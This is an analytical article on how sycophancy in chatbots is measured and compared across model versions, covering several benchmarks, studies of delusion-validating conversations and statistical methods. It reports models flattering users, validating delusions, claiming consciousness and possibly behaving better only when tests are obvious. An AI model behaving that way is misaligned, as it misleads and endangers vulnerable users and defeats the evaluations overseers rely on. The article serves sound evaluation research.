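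Other tests that count changes of position have the same problem. SYCON Bench counts how often a model changes sides over several rounds of disagreement. Pulipaka and colleagues applied this count to 55 conversations in which the user presented valid new evidence partway through. The count included a change of side in 25 conversations, but their own judge found nothing wrong with the model's behaviour in 14 of those. A developer who trained a chatbot to change its position in response to valid evidence could therefore make it appear more sycophantic on such a test.

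SycEval should detect the effect of training that rewards a model for conceding arguments, but it would miss a model that grovels while keeping the right answer. In the replication, the judge model that Pulipaka and colleagues had built for their own benchmark flagged mild accommodation, such as unwarranted flattery, hedging or going along with a false premise, in 37 exchanges that SycEval passed with the Gemini grader.

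A model can only abandon a correct answer if it gave one first, so *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of false medical claims, keeps only the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. This is sensible for a single model, but two versions may then be scored on different questions. Suppose the old version answers 60 questions correctly and then abandons 12 of those answers, or 20%. The new version does exactly the same on those 60 questions, but it also answers 20 harder ones correctly and then abandons 12 of those answers. Its rate is 24 out of 80, or 30%. The test makes the new version look more sycophantic, although it has become more knowledgeable and treats the original 60 questions the same way. Comparing the versions only on questions that both answer correctly at first would remove this effect.

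The study also includes trials in which the user states the false claim in the opening message. A wrong answer that matches the claim then counts as sycophantic, even though the model might have made the same mistake unprompted. Also asking each question without the claim would show how often the model makes the mistake on its own.

### How firmly the model held its answer

Even with the same questions, a rate of changed answers mixes the push of the user's claim with the lead, or firmness, of the model's own answer, the two quantities that Yao and colleagues separated in open models. If the model gives probability p(own) to its own answer and p(claimed) to the one that the user will suggest, then

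lead = ln p(own) − ln p(claimed)

The push is the amount by which the user's claim reduces this lead.

Suppose the correct answer is C, and a user's statement "I think the answer is B" lowers the log-odds of C over B by 2 in both the old and new versions of a chatbot. Without the statement, the old version gives C a probability of 70% and B 20%, so the log-odds are ln(3.5), or about 1.25. The statement lowers them to about −0.75, which makes B about twice as likely as C, and the model changes its answer. The new version starts with C at 97% and B at 1%, so the log-odds are about 4.57, and C is still about 13 times as likely as B after the statement. Across many such questions, the rate of changed answers would drop sharply even though the user's opinion shifted the log-odds exactly as much as before.

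This is close to what happened in the open models. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions that each model answered correctly into five groups by the size of the lead. The push varied between groups by a factor of two or three at most, while the lead grew several-fold, so the lead accounted for most of the variation in how often models changed their answers. A model that is more confident in its answer is less likely to change it, whether the suggestion is wrong or a valid correction.

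Some of a suggestion's effect on a model's answer comes from mentioning the option rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which is not an endorsement, had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. To measure how much a model defers to its users, a tester should subtract the effect of merely mentioning the option.

How firmly a model holds an answer matters less when the user objects after the model has answered, as in SycEval. In that setting, Yao and colleagues found that if the user named an alternative, some post-trained models gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their loosest ones. OLMo 2 switched every time, but Qwen2.5 switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers. When the user named no alternative, all the post-trained models were less likely to give up firmer answers.

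An outsider who can see the probabilities of the answers can compare two versions at equal leads. An outsider who can't see them could ask the chatbot each question many times in fresh conversations. An answer given 19 times in 20 is firmer than one given 12 times in 20. This measure is crude because it can't distinguish a lead of 5 from a lead of 10, but it's better than assuming that both versions' answers were equally firm. Yao and colleagues read the probabilities at a single answer letter, so their results don't directly cover models that reason at length before answering.

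Because the rate of changed answers depends on both the push and the lead, it can hide a change in training as well as falsely suggest one. If a developer adds a user-feedback reward that increases the push, and other training in the same update increases the lead, the rate may not change.

### Comfort and blame in personal advice

Most requests for personal advice have no reference answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test for these cases. The test treats sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in company. The original version covers five behaviours: comforting the user, absolving them of blame, hedging, recommending only mild steps such as breathing exercises, and accepting the assumptions behind a question.

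To measure blame, the researchers took 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In half of the posts, the top-voted comment had blamed the poster. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The top comment blamed them, but GPT-4o called the "intention to clean up" commendable and absolved them. For the other four behaviours, the researchers used 3,027 open-ended questions, each with a human reply, and had GPT-4o judge which of the behaviours each reply showed. Averaged over eight models, 76% of model replies comforted the user, compared with 22% of human replies, and 90% accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of human replies.

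The share of blamed posters that a chatbot absolves is easy to misread, because it partly reflects how harsh the chatbot is in general. When the models had to give a one-word verdict, Gemini 1.5 Flash absolved only 18% of the posters whom Reddit had blamed, and GPT-4o absolved 52%. But Gemini also blamed 47% of the posters whom Reddit had cleared, whereas GPT-4o blamed 5%. Gemini was harsher on both groups, and its overall accuracy was slightly lower (68% against 72%). If a new version of a chatbot absolves more of the posters Reddit blamed, a tester needs to check whether it also clears more of those Reddit cleared. If it does, it may have become more lenient in general rather than more discerning.

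A later release of ELEPHANT partly addresses this with 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing one conflict from both sides. If a model absolves both narrators, that suggests sycophancy even when nobody knows who was right. But the model might be lenient towards people in general rather than towards whoever is speaking, or neither party may have been at fault.

Comfort is difficult to interpret because a good reply may contain plenty of it. Pulipaka and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 50 of ELEPHANT's prompts in six styles. They told it to reach the conclusion that the evidence supported in five of the styles, and to agree with the user regardless in the sixth. The table gives the percentage of replies that ELEPHANT's judge flagged for each behaviour.

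| Style of reply | Comfort | Hedging | Accepted framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with the supported conclusion | 94 | 10 | 70 |
| Cold, with the supported conclusion | 8 | 0 | 76 |
| Direct instructions | 18 | 0 | 80 |
| Tentative suggestions | 52 | 100 | 84 |
| Help within the user's stated goal | 42 | 8 | 96 |
| Flattery and agreement regardless of evidence | 100 | 16 | 96 |

The comfort score barely separates warm, honest replies from flattering ones. The score for accepting the user's framing doesn't identify flattery either, since replies that helped the user pursue their own goal scored just as high. The researchers then had Luna write 200 deliberately cold replies without sympathy or hedging. ELEPHANT flagged only 2.5% of them for comfort and none for hedging, but the researchers' own judge rated 56.5% as ignoring or mishandling what the user had shared. That figure depends on their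 rubric, though their judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

So ELEPHANT's score for comfort is a poor measure of harm. This matters less for inferring changes in training, because a user-feedback reward can make a chatbot warmer before it makes it dishonest, and an outsider looking for traces of the reward would want to detect both changes. Cheng and colleagues also compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 personal queries in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained significantly more comfort and hedging, but did not differ significantly in mild recommendations or acceptance of the user's framing. If users' clicks favour the same things, a stronger user-feedback reward should increase comfort and hedging first.

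ELEPHANT should therefore detect the effect of rewarding sympathetic replies, but it scores one reply at a time, so it would miss a chatbot that is frank at first but gives in when the user pushes back. An overall score also depends on which measures it combines. Yang and colleagues scored open models by combining two rates of comforting the user with one of hedging and one of accepting the user's framing, so a model that had begun to absolve more wrongdoers could have kept the same score.

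### Long conversations with a suggestible user

The harm that worries people most develops over many messages. Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench simulates this with 30 conversations of 20 turns each. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker". Depending on the scenario, the seeker chases a conspiracy theory, brainstorms wild ideas or behaves manically. Each conversation starts from a fixed prompt, then develops freely, and the model under test isn't told that the user is simulated.

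In the version that The Decoder described, GPT-5 judged every round and rated the intensity of each protective or risky behaviour from 1 to 3. Protective behaviours included contradicting harmful statements, calming the user, steering towards safer topics and recommending professional help. Risky ones included flattery, affirming delusions, escalating emotions or conspiracy thinking, making wild claims about consciousness and giving dangerous advice. GPT-4o's line "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake" is a risky affirmation. The total is a weighted average from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer model. GPT-5 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

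An average like this can stay the same while the behaviour changes. Suppose it had just two equally weighted components, pushback and avoiding delusion validation. If a new version rises from 60 to 80 on the first and falls from 70 to 50 on the second, its total stays at 65. A tester interested in user feedback should look at the component scores, especially those for flattery and delusion validation. The benchmark has also since replaced its single judge with a panel of three models, so old and new published totals aren't strictly comparable.

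Spiral-Bench should detect whether training has rewarded a chatbot for enthusiasm that carries the user along, which excited users may well enjoy. Much of the trouble also occurs in long conversations. In the ten-turn conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues simulated, 94% of the sycophantic failures their judge cited came after the model's first reply. But a test built around spiralling users would probably not detect a chatbot that had only started agreeing with users' politics or giving in to them on arithmetic.

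Spiral-Bench may also miss cases where a model validates the delusions of other kinds of users. In 2025 Tim Hua ran a similar test on eleven models, with nine simulated users who became increasingly psychotic over 12 messages. Grok 4 played the users and graded the replies, partly on whether the model confirmed delusions or pushed back, and partly on criteria from a manual for treating psychosis. Claude 4 Sonnet was among the better models in these tests, though it had done poorly on Spiral-Bench, scoring below even the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT.

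Hua thought Claude was responding to the kind of person it seemed to be talking to. His simulated users were all under visible strain. They had typically been through a recent divorce, job loss or other setback, and had lost touch with friends and family. The simulated users in Spiral-Bench were less obviously in distress. Hua made two quick checks. Replacing Grok 4 with Kimi K2 as the simulated user did not seem to matter. When he pasted messages from both tests into Claude's public website, Claude gave alarming replies to the Spiral-Bench messages but not to those from his own test.

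Given these checks, differences in grading probably don't explain the whole disagreement, since Hua could see the contrast in the replies themselves. But the checks don't establish that distress caused the contrast, because the two sets of users also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would give the same user the same delusion with and without a recent divorce. If Hua is right, a developer could train a chatbot to recognise people in crisis and greatly improve its results on his test without changing how it treats cheerful enthusiasts. A tester who used only his nine users would then see a large improvement that might not appear on Spiral-Bench.

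### Correct answers and judgements about support

Of these tests, only SycEval relies on correct answers. A grader may misread a reply, but people can settle a dispute by checking the answer to a question such as "What is 15% of 80?" The Perez test has no correct answers, but it has a clear criterion, whether the model picked the user's side. ELEPHANT's verdicts on blame depend on the judgments of Reddit users. Its scores for comfort, and nearly all of Spiral-Bench, depend on someone's view of how supportive a chatbot should be.

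People reasonably disagree about how a chatbot should respond to delusions. In Hua's tests, Kimi K2 rejected users' delusions more forcefully than any other model and scored well on pushback. But the therapy manual favours exploring how a delusion affects the person over confronting it directly, so Kimi's replies were poor by that standard. If a new version of a chatbot were gentler with deluded users, one tester could therefore rate it worse than the old version and another could rate it better, based on the same replies.

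Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o was among the most sycophantic of their eight models and Gemini 1.5 Flash the least. Using SycEval, Fanous and colleagues found that Gemini was the most sycophantic of the models they tested and GPT-4o the least. Both results can be correct, because a model that sticks to a correct arithmetic answer when challenged may still tell people that they were right to leave rubbish in a tree.

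Averaging the tests would not produce a general sycophancy score, because the result would depend on how many tests of each kind were included. When SmolLM3 went through supervised fine-tuning, its SycEval score fell by 12.5 points while its Perez and ELEPHANT scores rose by 20.4 and 35.4. The average of the three rose by 14.4 points, which doesn't match the change on any one test. Adding two more pushback tests whose scores fell as much as SycEval's would have reduced that rise to less than 4 points for the same model.

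## What comparisons between chatbot versions have found

Researchers have published several comparisons of chatbot models since the April 2025 rollback. Most cover models released many months apart, and developers changed much more than any user-feedback reward in that time. The results differ on whether chatbots have become more sycophantic over the years.

### After the rollback

Steven Adler (2025) asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* whether restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o had solved the problem, and what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them before the launch. His article appeared nine days after OpenAI finished the rollback. Adler had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, such as tricking users into accepting insecure code.

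Rolling back to GG, the late-March version, may have only partly fixed the problem, because GG was itself too agreeable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test had found flattery in 20% of answers at the start of 2025, 35% under GG and 60% under HH, the April update. The rollback would have removed most of the increase, but ChatGPT would still have flattered users nearly twice as often as at the start of the year.

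Adler also doubted that developers could simply train sycophancy out of a model. He told *Fortune* that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious" (Goldman, 2025). A later version could then pass a test full of absurd business plans and still slant its advice towards what the user already wanted to do.

This worry became more pressing once OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. A company that screens candidate models with a test will tend to release ones that do well on it, even if they behave no better elsewhere. Outsiders who test models with similar prompts may therefore see a larger improvement than ordinary users do.

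### Two OpenAI models in the same delusional conversation

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and with three models from other companies. The researchers, from the City University of New York and King's College London, first recorded a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-5.0 Instant. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who gradually comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

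The researchers then gave each model this conversation as though the model had written the chatbot's side, and added a test message from Lee. In one message he proposes to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another to cut off his family. Each model answered 12 such messages three times, with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. It also answered four messages that made sense only after the whole conversation.

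Human raters scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. They gave each answer 0 to 3 points on four risky behaviours: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI. They did the same for four protective behaviours: challenging the delusion, showing concern, pointing Lee to outside help, and calming the conversation. The table gives the averages.

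| Model | Released | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The gap between the two OpenAI models was very large for a three-point scale, and it widened as the conversation went on. GPT-4o's risk score was 0.77 with no earlier conversation, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. GPT-4o denied being conscious when Lee asked in an opening message, but called itself "an emergent mind" after the full conversation. GPT-5.2, by contrast, became more protective as the conversation grew longer.

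Risk scores can't fall below zero, so the two models were at most 0.77 points apart on opening messages. They must have been at least 1.7 points apart after the full conversation, since GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.12 across all its answers. A tester who used only opening messages would have seen less than half that difference.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for including only five models and for using an adaptive, less controlled script. Five models is a small number. The adaptive script is a smaller problem, because the researcher improvised Lee's side only while recording the conversation, and every model then received the same recording.

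But the recording also prevented the models from steering the conversation. A model that would have challenged Lee at turn 10 still had to answer as Anima at turn 117. The study therefore measures how well a model recovers from a delusional conversation, and provides little evidence of how readily it would start one. If a user-feedback reward mainly made a chatbot drift into such conversations, this design could miss much of the effect.

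The choice of GPT-4o is a bigger problem for studying user feedback. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original release of May 2024, so their comparison spans 19 months and skips both HH and GG. The original GPT-4o also flattered users little, scoring 1.00 out of 3 for praising the user and lowest of the five models for warmth, yet it scored 2.13 for accepting delusions. A chatbot can evidently validate delusions without fawning, so a high delusion score is weak evidence that a developer trained the model to please.

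### Replaying conversations with real users

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 real people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, whereas Lee was fictional. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, each at most 20 messages long. At each user message, the tested model receives the original conversation up to that point and writes a reply. Later prompts contain the original chatbot's replies instead of the tested model's, so the tested model never influences what the user writes next.

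The researchers used GPT-5.1 to check replies for 16 behaviours, which they grouped into five categories. The delusional category includes endorsing a delusion, the sycophantic category includes attributing grand significance to the user's ideas, and the relational category includes expressing romantic affinity. The other two cover facilitating harm and discouraging it. For four of the categories, the table gives the percentage of replies that showed such behaviour, both in the original transcripts and from two models that replied to the same messages.

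| Category | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2 | 50.3 | 15.6 |
| Sycophantic | 62.2 | 35.5 | about 21 |
| Relational | 67.0 | 36.0 | 11.1 |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7 | 6.7 | under 1 |

GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies in these stretches, and possibly more, because the transcripts don't identify the model behind another 26%. It still scored far lower than the original replies when the researchers ran it again. Most of this gap could arise even if the model hadn't changed, because the researchers chose stretches in which the chatbot had already shown the behaviour they were looking for.

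To see why, suppose a model has a 50% chance of validating a delusion at each of 1,000 points in its conversations. It will do so at about 500 of them. If researchers keep only those 500 replies, the validation rate is 100%. When the same model answers the same 500 messages again, the rate falls to about 50%.

Selection may not explain the whole gap. In an online summary of the study, Moore and colleagues add that the original chats may have involved system prompts, memory of other conversations or different snapshots of GPT-4o, none of which the rerun reproduced.

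The original transcripts are a misleading baseline. GPT-5.4 reduced delusional behaviour by 70.6 percentage points compared with those transcripts, but by 34.7 points, about half as much, compared with GPT-4o's rerun.

Even the smaller figure may exaggerate the improvement, because most of the selected conversations are ones in which GPT-4o had done badly. Suppose two models each consistently fail in 50 of 100 situations, and 25 of those failures are shared. On a benchmark built from the first model's 50 failures, the first model fails every time and the second fails half the time, although they are equally bad overall. A test built from an old version's failures therefore tends to make later versions look better by comparison than they are. It can do the same for earlier versions, so comparisons between GPT-4o and its predecessors have the same problem.

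Subject to that caution, delusional behaviour rose and then fell across OpenAI's models, from 32.3% of replies in GPT-4 Turbo to around 50% in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and then to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. Across all the models they tested, Moore and colleagues found no reliable relationship between release date and the behaviours linked to delusions.

GPT-5.4 returned to roughly GPT-4 Turbo's level of sycophancy, but it showed delusional behaviour half as often and discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. If OpenAI had only undone whatever made GPT-4o more agreeable, GPT-5.4 should have resembled GPT-4 Turbo on all three measures. Training aimed at users in crisis would explain the results better than a weaker user-feedback reward alone, but the test can't confirm either explanation.

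Scores also varied within a single generation. Delusional behaviour appeared in 11.2% of replies from GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% from the full model and 18.0% from GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the three. A gap of a few points between two releases could therefore come from a difference in model size.

Moore and colleagues found that longer conversations made several results worse but had no clear effect on sycophancy. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in response to suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. They estimated that each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points and relational behaviour by about 6, even after accounting for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

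This seems to conflict with Nicholls and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.2 became safer as Lee's conversation went on. GPT-5.4 is a different model, but the conversations also differ. Lee's grows steadily more alarming, which gives a cautious model more reason to step in, while a real user's earlier messages may include plenty of ordinary chat. Whatever the explanation, testers can't assume that one correction for length will work for every version.

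### Models available at the same time

Models that one company offers at the same time can also differ greatly in sycophancy. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that Anthropic ran in June and early July 2025 on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and two of its own (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4). A version of Claude played the users in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, usually without being able to tell which model it was judging.

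Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. The most serious cases, in which a model encouraged a user who seemed psychotic or manic, were especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The models usually began by questioning the user's beliefs and suggesting help, then became encouraging a few turns after the user ignored the advice. Because Anthropic's own Opus 4 was among the worst, it's hard to attribute this result to a judge that favoured its maker.

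OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 and o3 at the same time, so the difference in sycophancy between them can't reflect a general change in company policy over time. Unlike GPT-4.1, o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. If a provider moved users from a model like GPT-4.1 to one like o3, an outsider could measure a sharp fall in sycophancy and mistake the switch between product lines for a change in how the company rewards user approval.

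Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are not meaningful, because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, but they regard clear differences between models as real. Comparing a later model with these six would require running the old and new models together on the same prompts, rather than comparing a new score with a published one.

### Whether sycophancy has grown over the years

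If commercial pressure were steadily increasing the weight that training gives to user approval, one might expect newer models to be more sycophantic in general. Two recent studies reached different conclusions about whether they are.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no clear trend. Their main experiment asked 1,500 people to make choices in tasks from economics and the social sciences, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. This form of sycophancy is subtle because every argument in a one-sided answer may be sound.

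To see whether their chatbot was typical, the researchers wrote 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each of 30 tasks, and sent them to 54 other models from eight companies. Their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but not significantly (p = 0.136), and the first few models in the series were moderately less sycophantic than the rest. A change at least this large would appear in about one in seven such comparisons even with no underlying trend, so the result leaves open whether sycophancy is growing.

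A Stanford study reached the opposite conclusion, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's 2026 article in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, *AI Models No Longer Make Up References, but Flatter More and More*. Owen Queen and a colleague collected 50 widely cited language model behaviours that researchers described between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the prompts from the original papers to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared in the newer models, after about 16 months on average, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

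The growth in sycophancy is more striking because Queen and his colleague chose behaviours that earlier studies had reported. Researchers tend to publish an effect when it looks strong, so many effects will probably shrink when someone repeats the test, as GPT-4o's delusional behaviour did. But only three of the 50 behaviours grew, and one or two could appear to grow by luck if many of the 50 had in fact stayed the same.

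The two studies can both be right, because they probably tested different behaviours. Conlon and Schwardmann looked at a chatbot's first reply to someone making a decision, while Queen and his colleague reused prompts from earlier papers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that most existing tests check whether a model explicitly agrees with the user's position or drops a correct answer. Models could have become more likely to do either without presenting more one-sided arguments in their first replies.

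The studies also tested different models. Conlon and Schwardmann's paper is dated May 2026, so it could not have covered later models, whereas Queen and his colleague tested models released as late as the end of that year. Conlon and Schwardmann also combined eight companies, so the average could stay flat if one company's models became more sycophantic while another's became less so.

The measured change also depends on which model the comparison starts with. If seven successive models scored 40, 48, 50, 49, 51, 50 and 50 on a sycophancy test, comparing the first with the last would show a rise of 10 points, but comparing the third with the last would show no change. Conlon and Schwardmann's series slightly resembles this example because its early models are less sycophantic. A straight trend line can also hide a rise followed by a fall, like the one in OpenAI's delusion scores from GPT-4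 Turbo to GPT-5.4.

Neither result is much evidence about user-feedback rewards, because a two-year trend combines the effects of every change that every developer made. Comparing two consecutive versions of one chatbot would be far more useful for a claim about one developer's training than comparing 54 models from eight companies.

### What the researchers inferred about rewards

None of these researchers concluded from test scores that a developer had changed a reward based on user feedback. Moore et al. and Bowman et al. reported how models behaved and did not try to trace the differences to a reward. Gubailovsky mentions that OpenAI had relied too heavily on users' ratings in April 2025, which may lead readers to link such ratings to the growth in sycophancy. But rerunning old prompts on new models can't show why the answers changed.

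Adler told Goldman that these problems are a side effect of how developers train models to be helpful and controllable. This explanation is about training methods in general, so it would apply to versions from both before and after the April update.

Nicholls told Futurism that the gap between models was "a result of specific engineering and alignment choices". The study supports a weaker version of this claim, that developers can build models that resist a delusional conversation, because two of the five models resisted one that drew in the other three. It doesn't identify the choices, which could include rewards, fine-tuning examples written with clinicians or many other things.

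Nicholls and colleagues note that reports of delusions linked to GPT-4o became common only about a year after its release, once updates had made it more sycophantic. They call the timing suggestive but acknowledge that growing public attention could also explain the surge. Their argument relies on press reports and OpenAI's own account because their experiment didn't include the updated versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, also attributes the difference to the company's policy choices without singling out a reward used in training.

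Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. It was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning, about twice the usual gap. Because this version was much more sycophantic than the models on the market, they concluded that companies could make their chatbots more sycophantic but currently choose not to.

Companies may have good reason not to make their chatbots more sycophantic. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. But their participants were making decisions in an experiment, and people who come to a chatbot for comfort may want more. Users preferred HH in OpenAI's A/B tests, even though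 many later complained about its flattery. If users' clicks match these participants' ratings, a user-feedback reward would increase sycophancy only until users tired of it, and a developer could then raise the weight on that reward further without making the chatbot more sycophantic.

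## Telling a real change from measurement noise

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so two runs of a sycophancy test on one unchanged model rarely give the same score. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that two scores from the same model can differ by more than the reported scores of two different models. Anyone comparing versions of a chatbot therefore needs to know how much the scores would differ if the developer had changed nothing.

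### Where the noise comes from

The first source of noise is that the model picks its words partly at random. If a model has a 40% chance of flattering the user on each of 300 prompts, the share of flattering answers will typically vary by about 3 percentage points from run to run.

The choice of prompts also adds noise, because the tester could have written 300 different ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if both models give the same answers every time the test is run, a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5. The gap of 2 is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

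A tester only has to rule out randomness in the answers to show that a chatbot now behaves differently on these particular prompts. Showing that it has become more sycophantic in general also requires accounting for the choice of prompts.

Simulated users add a third source of noise. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) reports that a simulated user with fixed instructions usually sent one to three more messages in its longest run of a task than in its shortest. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the success rate of a GPT-4o assistant on retail tasks also differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Replaying fixed messages avoids this problem, but a recorded "yes" may make no sense if the new version asks a different question (*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, 2026).

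Finally, judges make mistakes and disagree. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, two research assistants rated the same replies for sycophancy, and their ratings correlated at only 0.21. Each assistant's ratings correlated somewhat better with those of GPT-5, the judge model (0.38 and 0.42).

### Why conversations count and turns do not

A test with 14 conversations of 20 turns produces 280 scored replies, but replies in the same conversation are not independent. If a chatbot endorses a delusion at turn 5, that endorsement, and usually the user's response to it, can influence its reply at turn 6. If every conversation settled firmly into either validation or pushback, each would count as only one observation, and the effective sample size would be 14.

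Most tests fall somewhere between these extremes. If every pair of turns in a conversation has a correlation of ρ, then k turns give as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, each 20-turn conversation is equivalent to about 3 independent turns, so the test's 280 turns are equivalent to about 42. A tester who ignored this would report a margin of error that is too small by a factor of 2.6.

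In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) looked for measures that predicted manipulative replies in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and commercial chatbots. When the analysis treated turns as independent, 81 associations looked significant, but only 47 remained significant after correcting for the dependence between turns. On a separate set of conversations, 57% of the associations that passed the correction held up, compared with 30% of those that failed it. The share of false findings will differ in other data, but ignoring positive correlation between turns makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

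The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each conversation and calculate the margin of error from the spread between conversations, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* does. On the ChatGPT website, sycophancy averaged 1.66 per turn for GPT-4o (standard error 0.25) and 0.78 for ChatGPT-5 (standard error 0.17). The difference of 0.88 has a standard error of √(0.25² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.30, so it is about 2.9 standard errors from zero, which is good evidence of a difference even with 14 conversations per model. When software queried the two models directly, the difference was larger, at 1.21, but the scores varied more, so it was only 2.3 standard errors from zero.

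Sometimes even a conversation is too small a unit of analysis. Moore and colleagues' transcripts came from only 18 people, and every test message in the study by Nicholls and colleagues came from one fictional user. Collecting more replies to those messages would make the result for that user more precise, but researchers would still learn little about how the models treat anyone else.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

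Suppose a tester gives each of 300 unrelated prompts once to both the old and new versions of a chatbot. The old version gives a sycophantic answer to 120 of them (40%) and the new version to 138 (46%). These invented results break down as follows.

| | New version sycophantic | New version not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Old version sycophantic | 99 | 21 |
| Old version not sycophantic | 39 | 141 |

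A tester who treats the two sets of answers as independent samples would divide the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.46 − 0.40) / √(0.40 × 0.60/300 + 0.46 × 0.54/300) ≈ 1.5

Researchers usually call a difference significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A z of at least 1.5 in either direction would occur about 14% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 14. The researcher can say that the test didn't establish a change, but not that sycophancy stayed the same, because the interval also includes a large increase.

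The tester can get more out of the same data by comparing the versions prompt by prompt. On 240 prompts the two versions got the same verdict. The other 60 prompts changed, with 39 getting worse and 21 getting better. If the versions were equally sycophantic, each of these changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss:

z = (39 − 21) / √60 ≈ 2.3

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance between 2 and 3 times in 100. The confidence interval now runs from a 1-point rise to an 11-point rise. The researcher can say that the new version was more sycophantic on prompts of this kind, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Neither calculation shows why the answers changed.

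Testing both versions on the same prompts makes a real change easier to detect, because some prompts draw flattery from almost any version. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pairing scores by prompt reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two versions' scores. The reduction is larger when the same prompts tend to draw flattery from both versions.

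If the true increase in the example were 6 points, the paired test would detect it about 65% of the time and the unpaired test 32%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 430 prompts with pairing and 1,070 without. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the increase, so detecting a 2-point increase as reliably would take nearly 3,900 prompts even with pairing. Increases of that size were typical of the known-reward runs whose confidence intervals mostly overlapped the baseline's.

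Averaging several answers to each prompt also helps. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models must usually differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, but by only 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. However, treating ten answers to one prompt as if they came from ten different prompts would again exaggerate the precision.

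Testers could also make answers less random by lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much its word choices vary. Miller advises against this because it can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

None of these methods corrects for checking many behaviours and reporting only the ones that appeared to change. With 16 independent measures and no real change, at least one would appear significant at the 5% level 56% of the time.

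### Null tests and known changes

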